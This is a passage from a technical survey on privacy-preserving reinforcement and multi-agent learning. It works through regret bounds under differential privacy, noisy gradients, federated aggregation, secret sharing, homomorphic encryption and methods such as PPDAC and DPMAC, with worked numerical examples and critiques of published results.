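Joint differential privacy is of little use to operators that refuse to give their data to a common trainer, because it relies on a central learner. Local differential privacy fits their situation but reduces learning performance much more.

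### The price in regret

Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, calculated both losses from privacy, measured as regret, for one agent and for two players with opposite goals. For two players, regret is the total of what each could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy, rather than the reward lost during learning. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

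| Guarantee | One agent | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(H²SAT) | √(H²SABT) |
| Joint | √(H²SAT) + H³S²A/ε | √(H²SABT) + H³S²AB/ε |
| Local | √(H²SAT) + S²A√(H⁵T)/ε | √(H²SABT) + S²AB√(H⁵T)/ε |

S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, H is the number of steps in an episode, and T is the total number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1.

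For one agent with 10 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 10 and ε = 1, the ordinary regret term after T steps is √(5,000 · T). Joint privacy adds a constant 500,000. The two terms are equal at 50 million steps, and by 5 billion steps the privacy term adds 10% to the ordinary regret. Local privacy instead adds about 158,000 · √T, which is about 2,236 times the ordinary term for any T.

The agent cannot lose more than 1 per step, so a bound larger than the number of steps, T, is useless. Without privacy, the bound drops below T after 5,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for a base station that makes 50 decisions a second. With joint privacy it takes about 550,000 steps, or three hours, and with local privacy about 25 billion steps, or 16 years.

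The difference comes from how the noise accumulates. Qiao and Wang's algorithm counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and plans with noisy versions of these counts. Under joint privacy, the agent can add noise to totals over blocks of episodes of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It can then sum a few blocks to get any running total, so the total for 1,000 episodes contains noise from at most ten blocks.

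Under local privacy, each user must add noise to their own trajectory data before sharing it. With episodes of H = 10 steps and ε = 1, users add Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to counts that are either 0 or 1. Over a million episodes, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 28,000. If the agent visits all 50 state-action pairs equally often, the true total for each pair at a given step is only 20,000.

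All these figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or a better proof might lower them. Qiao and Wang also give lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat in every game. For two players, these are

- joint: √(H²S(A+B)T) + HS(A+B)/ε
- local: √(H²S(A+B)T) + √(HS(A+B)T)/ε

For one agent, A replaces A + B, up to a constant. In the example, joint privacy then adds at least about 500 to the regret, a thousandth of the upper bound. Local privacy adds at least about 22 · √T, a third of the ordinary term, whereas its upper bound is 2,236 times the ordinary term. The upper bounds have the optimal dependence on ε and the number of episodes, but nobody knows how the added regret must grow with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

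Adding a second player with five actions raises the joint privacy term to 2.5 million and the local one to 5,000 times the ordinary term. The upper bounds contain the product A · B because the algorithm counts joint actions, while the lower bounds contain only the sum A + B. Qiao and Wang suggest that methods that do not estimate the environment's dynamics might have smaller privacy terms, but leave this to future work.

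The two-player guarantee would not protect rival operators from each other. It covers one episode played by a pair of users and limits what other pairs or the central agent can learn about them. Within the episode, each player sees the state and the other's actions, and both follow a joint plan from the central agent that can require them to coordinate. Under local privacy, the bound also adds up across episodes, so an operator that takes part in 1,000 episodes at ε = 1 has a total bound of 1,000.

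### Clipping and noise

Neural networks do not keep counts, so designers add noise to the gradients. A gradient can be arbitrarily large, so they first clip it, shrinking it to length C if it is longer. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

The private policy gradient method of Rio and colleagues applies differential privacy to whole trajectories. Each user's trajectory produces one update, clipped to a length of at most C. After n users, the algorithm averages the updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation z · C / n to every parameter, and applies the result to the policy. A larger noise multiplier z gives stronger privacy, while a larger n allows less noise for the same privacy.

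The noise does more harm in larger networks, because the algorithm adds it to every parameter, while clipping limits the length of the whole update. With z = 1 and the 36,150 parameters of Nasir and Guo's network, the total length of the noise is about 190 · C / n, so the algorithm must average about 190 trajectories before the noise is no longer than the largest possible update.

Clipping also helps in reinforcement learning, where a single large update can ruin a policy. Rio and colleagues found that they could drop PPO's own limit on policy changes once they clipped the gradients for privacy.

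The method's bound holds even against an attacker who has the released policy, which is more than joint differential privacy requires. The table shows returns averaged over at least ten runs.

| Task | PPO without privacy | Private, less noise | Private, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 493.2 | 496.4 (z = 1) | 375.5 (z = 3) |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −82.1 | −83.0 (z = 1) | −89.8 (z = 3) |
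| Running robot | 2,105.5 | 1,548.9 (z = 0.05) | 1,328.4 (z = 0.1) |
| Hopping robot | 2,208.2 | 645.0 (z = 0.05) | 808.9 (z = 0.1) |
| Insulin dosing, version 0 | 78.9 | 109.9 (z = 0.1) | 17.2 (z = 0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, version 1 | 99.5 | 20.7 (z = 0.1) | −24.9 (z = 0.5) |

On the two simplest tasks, privacy barely reduced performance until ε approached 1. For dosing, Rio and colleagues put ε at about 38 for z = 0.1 and about 8 for z = 0.5, and say they reached these levels "with limited impact on performance". Their table shows a large drop at ε = 8 in both versions, though results varied widely between runs. At ε = 38, the mathematical limit on what an observer can learn is practically meaningless. The robot experiments used even less noise, with z = 0.05.

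On a problem with few states, their method had far lower regret than Chowdhury and Zhou's algorithm at both ε = 1 and ε = 5, although it was less stable. Chowdhury and Zhou's algorithm has a proved regret bound, but it was not the better choice on this problem.

### Replay buffers and linked steps

Rio and colleagues use each trajectory for only one update. Because no trajectory affects two updates directly, the total ε for the whole training run is the same as for one update. Methods with replay buffers lose this advantage. If an agent trains on 32 random steps from its buffer after every new step, it uses each step about 32 times, which adds up to about 32,000 uses for a trajectory of 1,000 steps.

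Random sampling reduces the privacy loss, because an observer cannot know which records an update used. If an update has ε = 1 for the records it uses, and each record has a 1% chance of selection, the update's ε for any one record is about 0.017. This helps protect single steps but hardly protects whole trajectories. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 steps and each update samples 1,000 of them. Each step has a 1% chance of selection, but a trajectory of 1,000 steps has a more than 99.99% chance of having at least one step in the sample.

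If the algorithm clips the gradient of each step to length C, ten steps from the same trajectory can together shift the sum by 10 · C, so noise scaled to protect one step is too small to protect the whole trajectory. Changing one step can also change the steps that follow, because the agent may reach a different state.

Another complication is that each user's data change the policy, which changes the actions that later users receive and therefore their data. The definitions in Qiao and Wang and in Chowdhury and Zhou solve this by describing each user by the responses they would give to every possible sequence of actions. The effect on later users then counts as part of the algorithm's output.

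An operator can avoid some of these problems by training once on a fixed set of old trajectories. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Cong, Gan and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in which the agent sees only part of what happens. For example, a shop that sells out of a product knows how many it sold but not how many more customers wanted one.

Their method, POOL, divides the possible actions into zones, adds Gaussian noise to counts and value estimates, and interpolates between the zones. It protects whole trajectories. To get within α of the best policy, it needs on the order of

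(1 + E) · H³ / α²

trajectories, where E is the cost of privacy. If E is 1, the operator needs twice as many trajectories as it would without privacy. Cong and colleagues say that the bound matches the best possible without privacy, but this is true only while E is small. In simulated stock control, POOL did better than existing methods. It needs to see all the raw trajectories, so it suits a single operator that wants to release a policy.

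### Federated learning

When several operators train together, either the server or the operators can add the noise. If the server adds it, the operators must trust the server with their exact updates. If each operator adds its own noise, the guarantee also holds against an honest-but-curious server. However, for the same protection with N operators, the noise in the averaged update is then √N times as large, which is 1.7 times for three operators and ten times for a hundred.

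Choosing which unit the noise protects is a separate decision. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Ranaweera and Nguyen, 2025) describes two common designs. Noise added during local training protects individual records, while noise added during the aggregation of updates protects a whole participant, in this case an operator.

Protecting a whole operator is hardly possible in a small group. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula requires z to be about 4.8. For a network with 36,150 parameters, the noise from a single release has these lengths:

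| What the noise protects | Units in the average | Length of the noise, compared with the largest possible update |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | 10,000 trajectories of one operator | 0.09 times |
| One operator | 3 operators | about 300 times |

Each of the three operators contributes a third of the average, and no algorithm can hide a third of its input and still learn much from that input. Small groups of operators can therefore realistically protect individual trajectories, but not an operator's contribution as a whole.

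Protecting each trajectory does not hide what all of an operator's trajectories have in common. Attacks on these shared features would still be possible unless the noise happened to obscure them.

Operators may also want different levels of privacy. In the method of Xu and colleagues, each participant sets its own ε, clips the gradient of every record and adds its own noise before uploading. Participants that choose a smaller ε add more noise, so the server selects them less often. Selecting participants this way raised accuracy by up to 10% on one image recognition benchmark, compared with the usual selection by amount of data. But the model learns less from the most cautious participants, so an operator that wants strong privacy may end up with a policy that suits others better.

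Under the usual calculation, the privacy loss grows with every round. In *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* (Chen, Liang and Tu, 2026), the total can instead level off at a constant. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) explains that a similar result requires the parameters to stay within fixed limits and the attacker to see only the final model. A server that receives an update every round sees far more, so operators who distrust the server generally cannot rely on this result.

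Without a server, each agent sees only some of the messages, but local differential privacy assumes an attacker can see all of them, which requires heavy noise. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that depend instead on what each agent can learn about each other agent. A distant agent receives less information, so the privacy bound against it can be stronger.

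In another method, two neighbours agree on secret noise that cancels out. If one adds 7 and the other subtracts 7, their average does not change, but anyone who sees only one of the messages learns less. A smaller amount of independent noise protects the average itself. The guarantee fails if an attacker obtains the secrets.

Most of this theory comes from supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the model. In 2020, Ono and Takahashi published a distributed actor-critic method with local differential privacy, but Chowdhury and Zhou note that it has no regret guarantee. According to Qiao and Wang, the same is true of four papers that add noise to messages between agents, including the private value decomposition of Gohari and colleagues.

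Operators could still adapt the method of Rio and colleagues. Each would clip the update from every trajectory, average the clipped updates, add noise and upload the result, then never use those trajectories again. The server would see only noisy updates, so the privacy bound for each trajectory would hold no matter how many rounds followed. This bound would not guarantee that the agents learn a good policy.

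### Checking a claim

NIST asked for comments on the draft guidelines by Near and Darais, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title. NIST wanted to help organisations judge the promises of privacy software sellers. According to NIST, the changes from the draft made the wording more precise.

The draft warns against comparing values of ε on their own. The same algorithm with the same noise and a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10^−20. Near and Darais recommend using δ = 0.00001 for most comparisons and reporting the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion. Even with the same ε and δ, two guarantees are not comparable if one protects a single event and the other protects a user.

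Adding noise to one release does not protect other releases computed from the same data. In FedDIA, for example, adding noise to the policy parameters would leave each robot's two average returns exposed. The average rewards that data owners send in FGRPO would be exposed in the same way.

Near and Darais also advise using well-tested libraries for differential privacy instead of writing custom code, because small mistakes can break the guarantee. Even correct software protects only what it releases. An operator must still secure the raw trajectories, because the noise in the policy does not protect them if they are stolen.

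## What do encryption and secret sharing protect, and what do they leave exposed?

Cryptography can hide the inputs to a calculation and, unlike differential privacy, still give the exact result. Operators can use it to add up values or model updates without showing them to each other or to a server. But it does not limit what the result reveals, so operators often need differential privacy too.

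### Adding numbers in pieces

Suppose three agents hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2 and want to learn only the total. In additive secret sharing, each agent splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Agent 1 picks 31 and 55 at random, and its third piece must then be 18, because 31 + 55 + 18 = 104. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other agents.

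| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds 4 | 31 | 55 | 18 |
| Agent 2 holds 7 | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| Agent 3 holds 2 | 9 | 80 | 13 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 2 | 55 | 56 |

Each agent adds up the pieces in its column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 113, which gives the total, 13.

Someone who holds only two of a number's three pieces learns nothing about it. If the pieces add up to the number modulo 100, then 31 and 55 fit the number 4 if the missing piece is 18, and the number 90 if it is 4. Every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, however much computing power an attacker has. Most encryption is weaker in this respect because it relies on problems that nobody can solve quickly.

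Values in reinforcement learning have decimals and can be negative. The usual solution is to multiply by a power of ten, round, and use the upper half of the range for negative numbers. With one decimal place and modulo 100, −1.5 becomes 85. In practice the modulus is very large, so that no total can exceed the range.

### A joint value without a central learner

Gohari and colleagues used this kind of addition to train value decomposition networks, which approximate the joint value by a sum of the agents' own values. For one stored time step, the gradient for agent i's parameters is

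−2 · ( r + m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ) · ∂Qᵢ/∂θᵢ

where r is the team reward and

mᵢ = γ · max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

The bracket is the shared error, which depends on every agent's data but is the same for all of them. The last factor depends only on agent i's own network and experience. In the earlier example with three operators, the shared error was 0.7. If the operators' best next values were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their messages would be −0.75, −0.40 and −0.15, and adding these to the team reward of 2.0 gives 0.7.

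In privacy-engineered value decomposition, training works as follows:

1. The agents play an episode, and each stores its own part.
2. They draw random episodes from storage and tell each other which ones they drew.
3. Each agent computes its messages for those episodes, and the agents add them up by secret sharing.
4. Each agent multiplies the bracket by its own local factor and averages the result over each episode.
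5. It clips each episode's gradient, adds Gaussian noise and updates its own network.

Apart from rounding, the first four steps give the same gradients as a central learner would. The agents therefore learn a joint action-value function without anyone collecting their trajectories, but the method still has the limitations of using a sum.

The method assumes a team reward that every agent knows. Operators with separate rewards could each add their own to their message, because the bracket needs only the total, but nobody could check whether those rewards were true.

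The messages are small. With 27 base stations, each station would send one piece and then its sum to each of the 26 others, a total of 52 numbers per time step. A batch of 32 steps would take 1,664 numbers per station, less than 5% of the 36,150 parameters in Nasir and Guo's network.

### One small battle

Gohari and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft, with three agents fighting three enemies. Without noise, the agents won about as often as with central training, whether they sent their messages openly or used secret sharing. Both versions won more often than independent Q-learning. With noise, the agents reached about 80% of the original method's win rate at ε = 2.90 and δ = 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

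One small battle is weak evidence about larger teams or harder tasks. Gohari and colleagues also did not plot the noisy version against independent learners, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of cooperation remains after noise is added.

The 80% probably also overstates how well the method works. The noisy agents' win rate swung widely during training. Whenever a test showed a win rate above a threshold, Gohari and colleagues saved that model as an anchor, raised the threshold, and penalised later models for moving away from the anchor. Keeping the best of many noisy test results favours lucky ones. If agents always had a true win rate of 60% and each test consisted of 32 battles, the best of 20 tests would show about 76% on average.

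The privacy guarantee is also narrower than it looks:

- **One episode.** The bound protects one episode in an agent's storage. An observer who starts out 50% sure that an episode was in the data can become about 95% sure. Habits that an operator shows in every episode get no such protection.
- **Outsiders only.** The noise protects an agent's network against people who watch it act. Other agents receive the exact brackets, without noise. They also know which episodes each update used, although the privacy calculation relies on that being secret.
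- **A large δ.** Gohari and colleagues cite a guideline that δ should be below 1/n^1.1 for n records. Their δ fits about 1,000 episodes. Training lasted about 400,000 steps, so there were that few episodes only if battles averaged some 400 steps, which is long for three soldiers a side.

The two published versions also state the privacy theorem differently. In the conference version, Gohari and colleagues prove that an episode takes part in at most B updates, where B is the size of the storage, and count the privacy loss of B updates. The extended version divides that loss by the buffer throughput, which sets how often the agents update. Both report the same ε and δ, but the formulas agree only if the throughput is 1.

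### What a sum gives away

Secret sharing hides everything except the total, but the total may be enough to reveal an agent's number. With two agents, each can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. No protocol can prevent this, because both are supposed to learn the total. With three agents, each learns the sum of the other two agents' numbers, and any two that collude can work out the third's.

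Changes in membership can also reveal an operator's contribution. If three operators compute a total of 13, one leaves, and the other two compute a total of 11 from unchanged numbers, the difference shows that the departed operator held 2. Operators that want to hide their own contributions need a large group, a stable group, or added noise.

### Hiding updates from a server

A federated server also needs only the sum of the agents' updates, but each update may have thousands or millions of parameters, and some agents may go offline midway. Secure aggregation lets the server see the sum without seeing any single update. In *SoK*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) surveyed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that masking was the most common technique in federated learning. In masking, each pair of agents agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its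 update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share the mask 31, agents 1 and 3 share 62, and agents 2 and 3 share 15. Modulo 100, the server receives:

- 4 + 31 + 62 = 97 from agent 1
- 7 − 31 + 15 = 91 from agent 2
- 2 − 62 − 15 = 25 from agent 3

The masks cancel, and the total is again 13.

If agent 3's message never arrives, the server gets 88 instead of 11, because nothing cancels the masks 62 and 15. The remaining agents can reveal those two masks. But if agent 3's message was only late, the server can then remove the masks from it and read agent 3's value, 2. Protocols can prevent this by giving each agent a second mask of its own and revealing only one kind of mask for each agent.

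Agents can also prepare for dropouts with threshold secret sharing, in which a chosen number of pieces is enough to recover the secret. To hide the number 4, an agent draws a line that starts at 4 and has a random slope, say 30, modulo 101. The three pieces are the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 34, 64 and 94. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the number, while one piece reveals nothing about it. One holder can drop out, but any two can collude to read the number. If all three pieces are required, two colluders learn nothing, but a single dropout stops the calculation.

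Larger groups have more room between these extremes. In *DisAgg* (2026), a committee computes the sum, but it must grow as more participants drop out or collude, and the running time grows in proportion to the combined rate of dropouts and collusion. With 10,000 participants and a model of 10,000 parameters, the protocol was at least three times as fast as OPA, an earlier design.

Another option is to spread the work over several servers. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026) had each participant split its update into three pieces, one for each of three servers. Each server adds up the pieces it receives and sends the total to a main server. Secret sharing raised the training time from 112 to 138 minutes without noise, and from 172 to 203 minutes with noise. The main server needs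 all three totals, so one failure stops the round, and if all three servers collude they can read every upload. The model had only three parameters and at most six participants trained it, so these times are weak evidence for large networks.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, a server can add numbers that it cannot read, and it need not learn even the total. The Paillier system, which two of the methods below use, turns multiplication of encrypted numbers into addition of the hidden ones. A toy version has the public key 15 and encrypts a number m as

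(1 + 15 · m) · r¹⁵ modulo 225

where r is a random number that has no factor in common with 15. With r = 2, 4 and 7, the numbers 4, 7 and 2 become 173, 169 and 58. Anyone can multiply these and get 146 modulo 225. Someone who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 can decrypt the result. They raise 146 to the fourth power modulo 225, which gives 106, subtract 1 and divide by 15 to get 7, then multiply by 4 and reduce modulo 15. The answer is 13. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to factor them on an ordinary computer.

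Someone has to hold the private key. If every agent has a copy, any agent that intercepts another's upload can read it. Capano and colleagues describe threshold versions, in which agents hold pieces of the key and can decrypt only together.

The measured costs vary widely:

| Study | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|
| Heart disease model | 5.4 megabytes per update; 0.013 seconds to encrypt and 0.007 to decrypt |
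| FedHENet | 2.25 times as much data to send; under 5% more computing time |
| FedBit, ordinary processor | 52% of the time per round for an image model |
| FedBit, special hardware | 4.5% of the time per round for the same model |

The heart disease figures come from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026). *FedHENet* (2026) needs only one round of training, and its overhead grows in proportion to the number of participants. *FedBit* (2025) reports that an older system, BatchCrypt, took 1,643 seconds to encrypt an update that the special hardware encrypted in 0.42 seconds. Encryption should be practical for a small network that an operator uploads once an hour, as in Nasir and Guo's case. At FedHENet's ratio, each upload would grow from 145 to about 325 kilobytes.

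### Learning from encrypted experience

Encrypted addition is enough for averaging updates, but Q-learning also needs a maximum, and comparing encrypted numbers is much harder than adding them. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright, 2008) starts with SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the value of the next action the agent takes. In the paper's simplest case, agent A has learned a Q-table and agent B continues the training. Agent A encrypts the table and sends it to B, which updates the entries without being able to read them.

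In the report's first Q-learning example, an old value of 4, a reward of 2 and a next value of 6 led to a correction of 0.1. Encryption works on whole numbers, so the agents store every value and reward multiplied by 100 and multiply the update rule by 20. B then computes

2 · 200 + 1 · 600 − 2 · 400 = 200

under encryption. A short protocol between the two agents divides this by 20, which gives 10, the scaled version of 0.1.

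Sakuma and colleagues also covered the case where agents act at the same time and each sees only its own part of the state. The two agents, A and B, keep a table with an entry for each combination of joint state and joint action, encrypted so that neither can decrypt it alone. To hide which entry it needs, A sends B every entry that matches A's own state and action, and B picks the right one. If each agent has 100 states and 10 actions, the table has a million entries, and A sends 2,000 of them for each update.

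For Q-learning, an added protocol finds the largest value privately. The agents learn the policy that a central learner would find, and nothing beyond what they could work out from that policy and their own data. This is a stronger result than learning a sum of separate values, but the Q-table grows with the number of joint actions, and the proof assumes honest-but-curious agents. The guarantee also does not limit what the policy itself reveals.

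Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2018), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, avoided joint values altogether. The agents run 1,000 trials and need to know only which ten went best:

1. The agents form a chain. Agent 1 creates the keys, encrypts its own return from each trial and passes the results on.
2. Each following agent adds its own encrypted returns.
3. The last agent multiplies all the totals by one secret positive number, shuffles the trials and sends them back.
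4. Agent 1 decrypts the scrambled totals and reports the positions of the ten highest.
5. The last agent undoes the shuffle, and every agent adjusts its policy to its own records of those ten trials.

On six standard problems, the encrypted method found policies as good as those from the unencrypted version. It took about 7,000 seconds, or about 400 seconds on 40 processor cores, while the unencrypted version took 4 to 12 seconds. Encryption and decryption took up nearly all of the encrypted method's running time.

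Agent 1 can learn the ratios between the totals, because they are all multiplied by the same secret number. Wu and colleagues are wrong to write that it cannot learn even the numerical relationship between them. If the totals are 4, 7 and 2 and the secret number is 3, agent 1 sees 12, 21 and 6, and can work out that the best trial earned 3.5 times as much as the worst, though not which trials these were. Collusion exposes more. Agent 3 receives the encrypted sum of the first two agents' returns, and if it shows this to agent 1, agent 1 can decrypt it and subtract its own returns to get agent 2's.

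*PP-MARL* (Yuan, Chung and Fu, 2022) keeps a central node but gives it less information. Each agent has a local critic that turns the agent's observation and action into one number. The central node combines these numbers into a joint value with a neural network, while the observations, actions and rewards stay with the agents. If the numbers are encrypted, the node can add them but cannot apply the network's nonlinear functions. Either the agents compute those functions for the node, which takes many extra messages, or the network uses only linear functions.

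Yuan and colleagues tested this with three drones that had to cover three places. They measured privacy by an attacker's error in guessing private data from what the agents shared.

| Method | Places covered per episode | Data sent (megabytes) | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 5.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Central critic that sees all experience | 6.9 | 0.34 | 0 |
| PP-MARL | 9.4 | 0.03 | 0.064 |
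| PP-MARL, encrypted, agents help | 9.4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| PP-MARL, encrypted, linear | 8.8 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| PP-MARL with noise | 8.3 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Without encryption, the attacker's error is much closer to that of an attacker who sees everything than one who sees nothing. This error depends on the attack that Yuan and colleagues chose, and they report no ε for the noise. The linear version supposedly sends no more data than the unencrypted one, which is surprising because encryption normally makes messages larger.

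The agents also leak information about their rewards during training. The node sends each agent an estimate of its reward, and the agent returns the average squared error. For a single step, an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.25 mean that the reward was either 1.5 or 2.5. Averaging over a larger batch makes this inference less precise.

More recently, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) announced a deep reinforcement learning system that learns and makes decisions on data that stay encrypted throughout. This would suit an operator that wants to rent computing power without showing its data to the provider. But Capano and colleagues found that training a model on encrypted data could be about 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning with encrypted updates was about ten times faster than training on encrypted data.

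### Noise that nobody can remove

Agents can also protect the total and the finished model by adding noise to their updates before encrypting them. With secure aggregation, only the total has to be noisy enough, so each agent can add less noise than it would need to hide its own update. If the total needs noise with variance σ², each of the N agents adds noise with variance σ²/N.

However, each agent knows its own noise and can subtract it. If three operators add equal shares of the noise, one can remove a third of the variance, and two that collude can remove two thirds. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each add noise with variance σ²/2, so that σ² remains after any one of them subtracts its own. The total noise then has a standard deviation 22% higher than a trusted party would need to add.

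If any two of the three may collude, each must add the full σ², as it would without encryption. A hundred operators guarding against at most ten colluders need only 5% more noise than a trusted party would. Dropouts cause a similar problem, because their share of the noise is lost too.

Capano and colleagues describe protocols in which several servers generate the noise jointly, so that nobody knows it or can subtract it. These protocols need more computing and communication. The servers must also be separate enough that they do not all collude, which is hard for rivals to check.

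Wei and colleagues had each participant add all the noise its own update needed, so secret sharing could not reduce the noise in their system. They still report better accuracy with secret sharing than with noise alone, explaining 97% of the variation in the test data instead of 94%. The shares add up to the same noisy total, so the difference must come from something else, such as chance. Their ε of 0.1 covers only one round. Over the 2,436 rounds they needed, their formula gives a total ε of about 47 with a δ of 10⁻⁴, which is too high to guarantee much privacy.

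Only 27% of the systems surveyed by Capano and colleagues protect everything one user contributes, and the others protect single records. Google combines masking with noise at a large scale to train its phone keyboard's next-word predictions. Because so many phones take part, each can add a small share of the noise, which three mobile operators cannot do.

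## How strong are the guarantees in the multi-agent systems built so far?

Several research groups have built complete systems in which agents learn or act together while protecting their data. A small ε is hard to interpret without knowing what the guarantee protects, from whom and for how long. It also matters how much reward the agents lose, because they could keep their data private simply by sharing nothing.

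### Cooperating through rankings

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents cooperate by telling each other only which stretches of time went better for them. In their method, PPDAC, each agent tries to maximise its own return plus half of the other agents' average return. The agents do not share observations, actions or rewards. Training works as follows:

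1. A central server picks two short stretches of time, such as steps 101–110 and 501–510, and asks every agent which it preferred.
2. Each agent looks up its own records. It scores a stretch by adding up its rewards and its critic's estimate of what comes afterwards. It answers "first", "second" or, if the scores differ by less than 0.25, "equal".
3. The server stores the answers. Each agent trains a network that turns its own observations and actions into a "cooperation reward", which should explain how the other agents ranked the stretches.
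4. Each agent trains one critic on its own reward and another on the cooperation reward, and uses both to improve its policy.

Agents can hide their true preferences with randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. With probability ζ, an agent picks one of the three answers at random, and otherwise it tells the truth. A random pick is sometimes the truth too, so the agent gives the true answer with probability 1 − 2ζ/3 and each false answer with probability ζ/3. The logarithm of the ratio is the privacy bound:

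ε = ln( (3 − 2ζ) / ζ )

| ζ | True answer | Each false answer | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 0.56 |

The random answers favour neither stretch, so they largely average out over many rankings, and agents can still learn from them.

Ahmed and Ghasemi compared PPDAC with independent learners and with agents that share all their experience, using three training runs for each method. In their coin game, each agent has its own room, earns 1 for a coin and loses 0.5 for hitting a bomb. In the simplest version, two agents each have two levers that affect only the other's room. One lever always produces a coin and the other always a bomb. Independent learners and agents that shared experience earned little. PPDAC agents learned to send each other coins even at ζ = 0.8, though stronger noise made learning slightly slower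 and the final reward slightly lower.

In the test with three agents and four levers, one lever always gave a coin to the agent that pulled it, but 90% of the time it also put bombs in the other rooms. PPDAC again earned the most, with its best result at ζ = 0.4. With only three runs, that result may be chance, although Ahmed and Ghasemi suggest that the noise may also have prevented overfitting.

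PPDAC's advantage over independent learning mostly disappeared in foraging, where agents collect food and can see one another. All the methods performed about equally well in three of the four foraging tests, although Ahmed and Ghasemi write that PPDAC consistently outperforms independent learning. In the fourth test, where every piece of food required two agents, agents using PPDAC or shared experience collected nearly all the food, and independent learners did worse.

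The coin game is also a weak test of PPDAC, because neither of the methods it was compared with gives agents a reason to help each other. The tests did not include a comparison with agents that exchange their true rewards, which would have shown how much PPDAC loses by using rankings instead.

### One ranking or a thousand

The theorem for PPDAC bounds what one answer reveals. If an agent answers 1,000 questions at ε = 0.56 each, adding the losses gives a total ε of 560. A tighter calculation gives about 240 at δ = 0.00001, which is still too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Ahmed and Ghasemi do not report how many questions each agent answered, but their shortest runs lasted 10 million steps, so even one question every 10,000 steps would reach 1,000 questions.

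Repeated questions about similar situations are also a practical weakness. If an agent's true preference is the same in 100 questions, then at ζ = 0.8 its most common answer is the true one about 98% of the time. This would apply to an operator whose priorities stay the same from day to day. Ahmed and Ghasemi recognise the problem and suggest a form of randomised response designed for repeated questions, but leave it to future work.

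Their privacy analysis also assumes that the agents' observations do not overlap. The observations do overlap in foraging, so the guarantee does not apply to any of those four tests. Even separate observations can still reveal what another agent did. In the two-agent coin game, a coin that appears in one room shows which lever the other agent pulled.

The server receives each agent's answers separately, but the agents add the noise before sending them, so they do not have to trust the server with their true preferences. They do have to trust one another, because an operator could steer its rivals by ranking dishonestly. Nobody could prove it, since any false answer could be noise from randomised response.

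### Noise in learned messages

PPDAC's agents exchange information only during training. *DPMAC* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that also send each other messages while they work, and these messages can reveal what each agent currently sees.

The starting example is a small game in which each agent holds a 0 or a 1 and must guess the total. If each agent sends a coin flip instead of its number half the time, ε = 1.10. If two of an agent's ten partners hold a 1, the messages it receives add up to 3.5 on average, 2.5 from coin flips and 1 from truthful answers. An agent that knows how often the others flip coins can subtract 2.5 and double the result, which gives 2. Its guess is right on average, though any single guess can be far off.

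DPMAC trains neural networks to make such corrections. Each agent's sender network turns the agent's observation and action into the mean and variance of a message of eight numbers. The agent draws a message from this distribution, adds Gaussian noise and sends it. A receiver network combines the incoming messages for the policy. During training, the receivers' errors are passed back to the senders, which learn to allow for the noise. If the best messages have a variance of 3 and the privacy noise has a variance of 1, a sender can learn to use a variance of 2, but it cannot compensate for noise with a variance above 3.

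Zhao and colleagues tested teams on three simulated tasks. The table compares DPMAC with agents that had the same central training but sent no messages. The bound covers the messages of either one step or a whole episode.

| Task | One step, ε = 1 | One step, ε = 0.1 | One episode, ε = 1 | One episode, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach landmarks without colliding | Better | Better | Better | Better |
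| Reach a landmark that only the partner knows | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Chase faster prey | Better | Better | Better | Worse |

At ε = 0.1 per step, two older communication methods with the same noise did worse than agents that did not communicate, so learning to account for the noise helps. At ε = 0.01, DPMAC still worked on the first two tasks but got much worse at chasing prey.

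The second task is the most revealing because an agent depends on its partner to know where to go. DPMAC did better than the silent agents when it added no noise but only about as well when it added noise for privacy, so privacy removed most of the benefit of communicating.

### What the message bound leaves out

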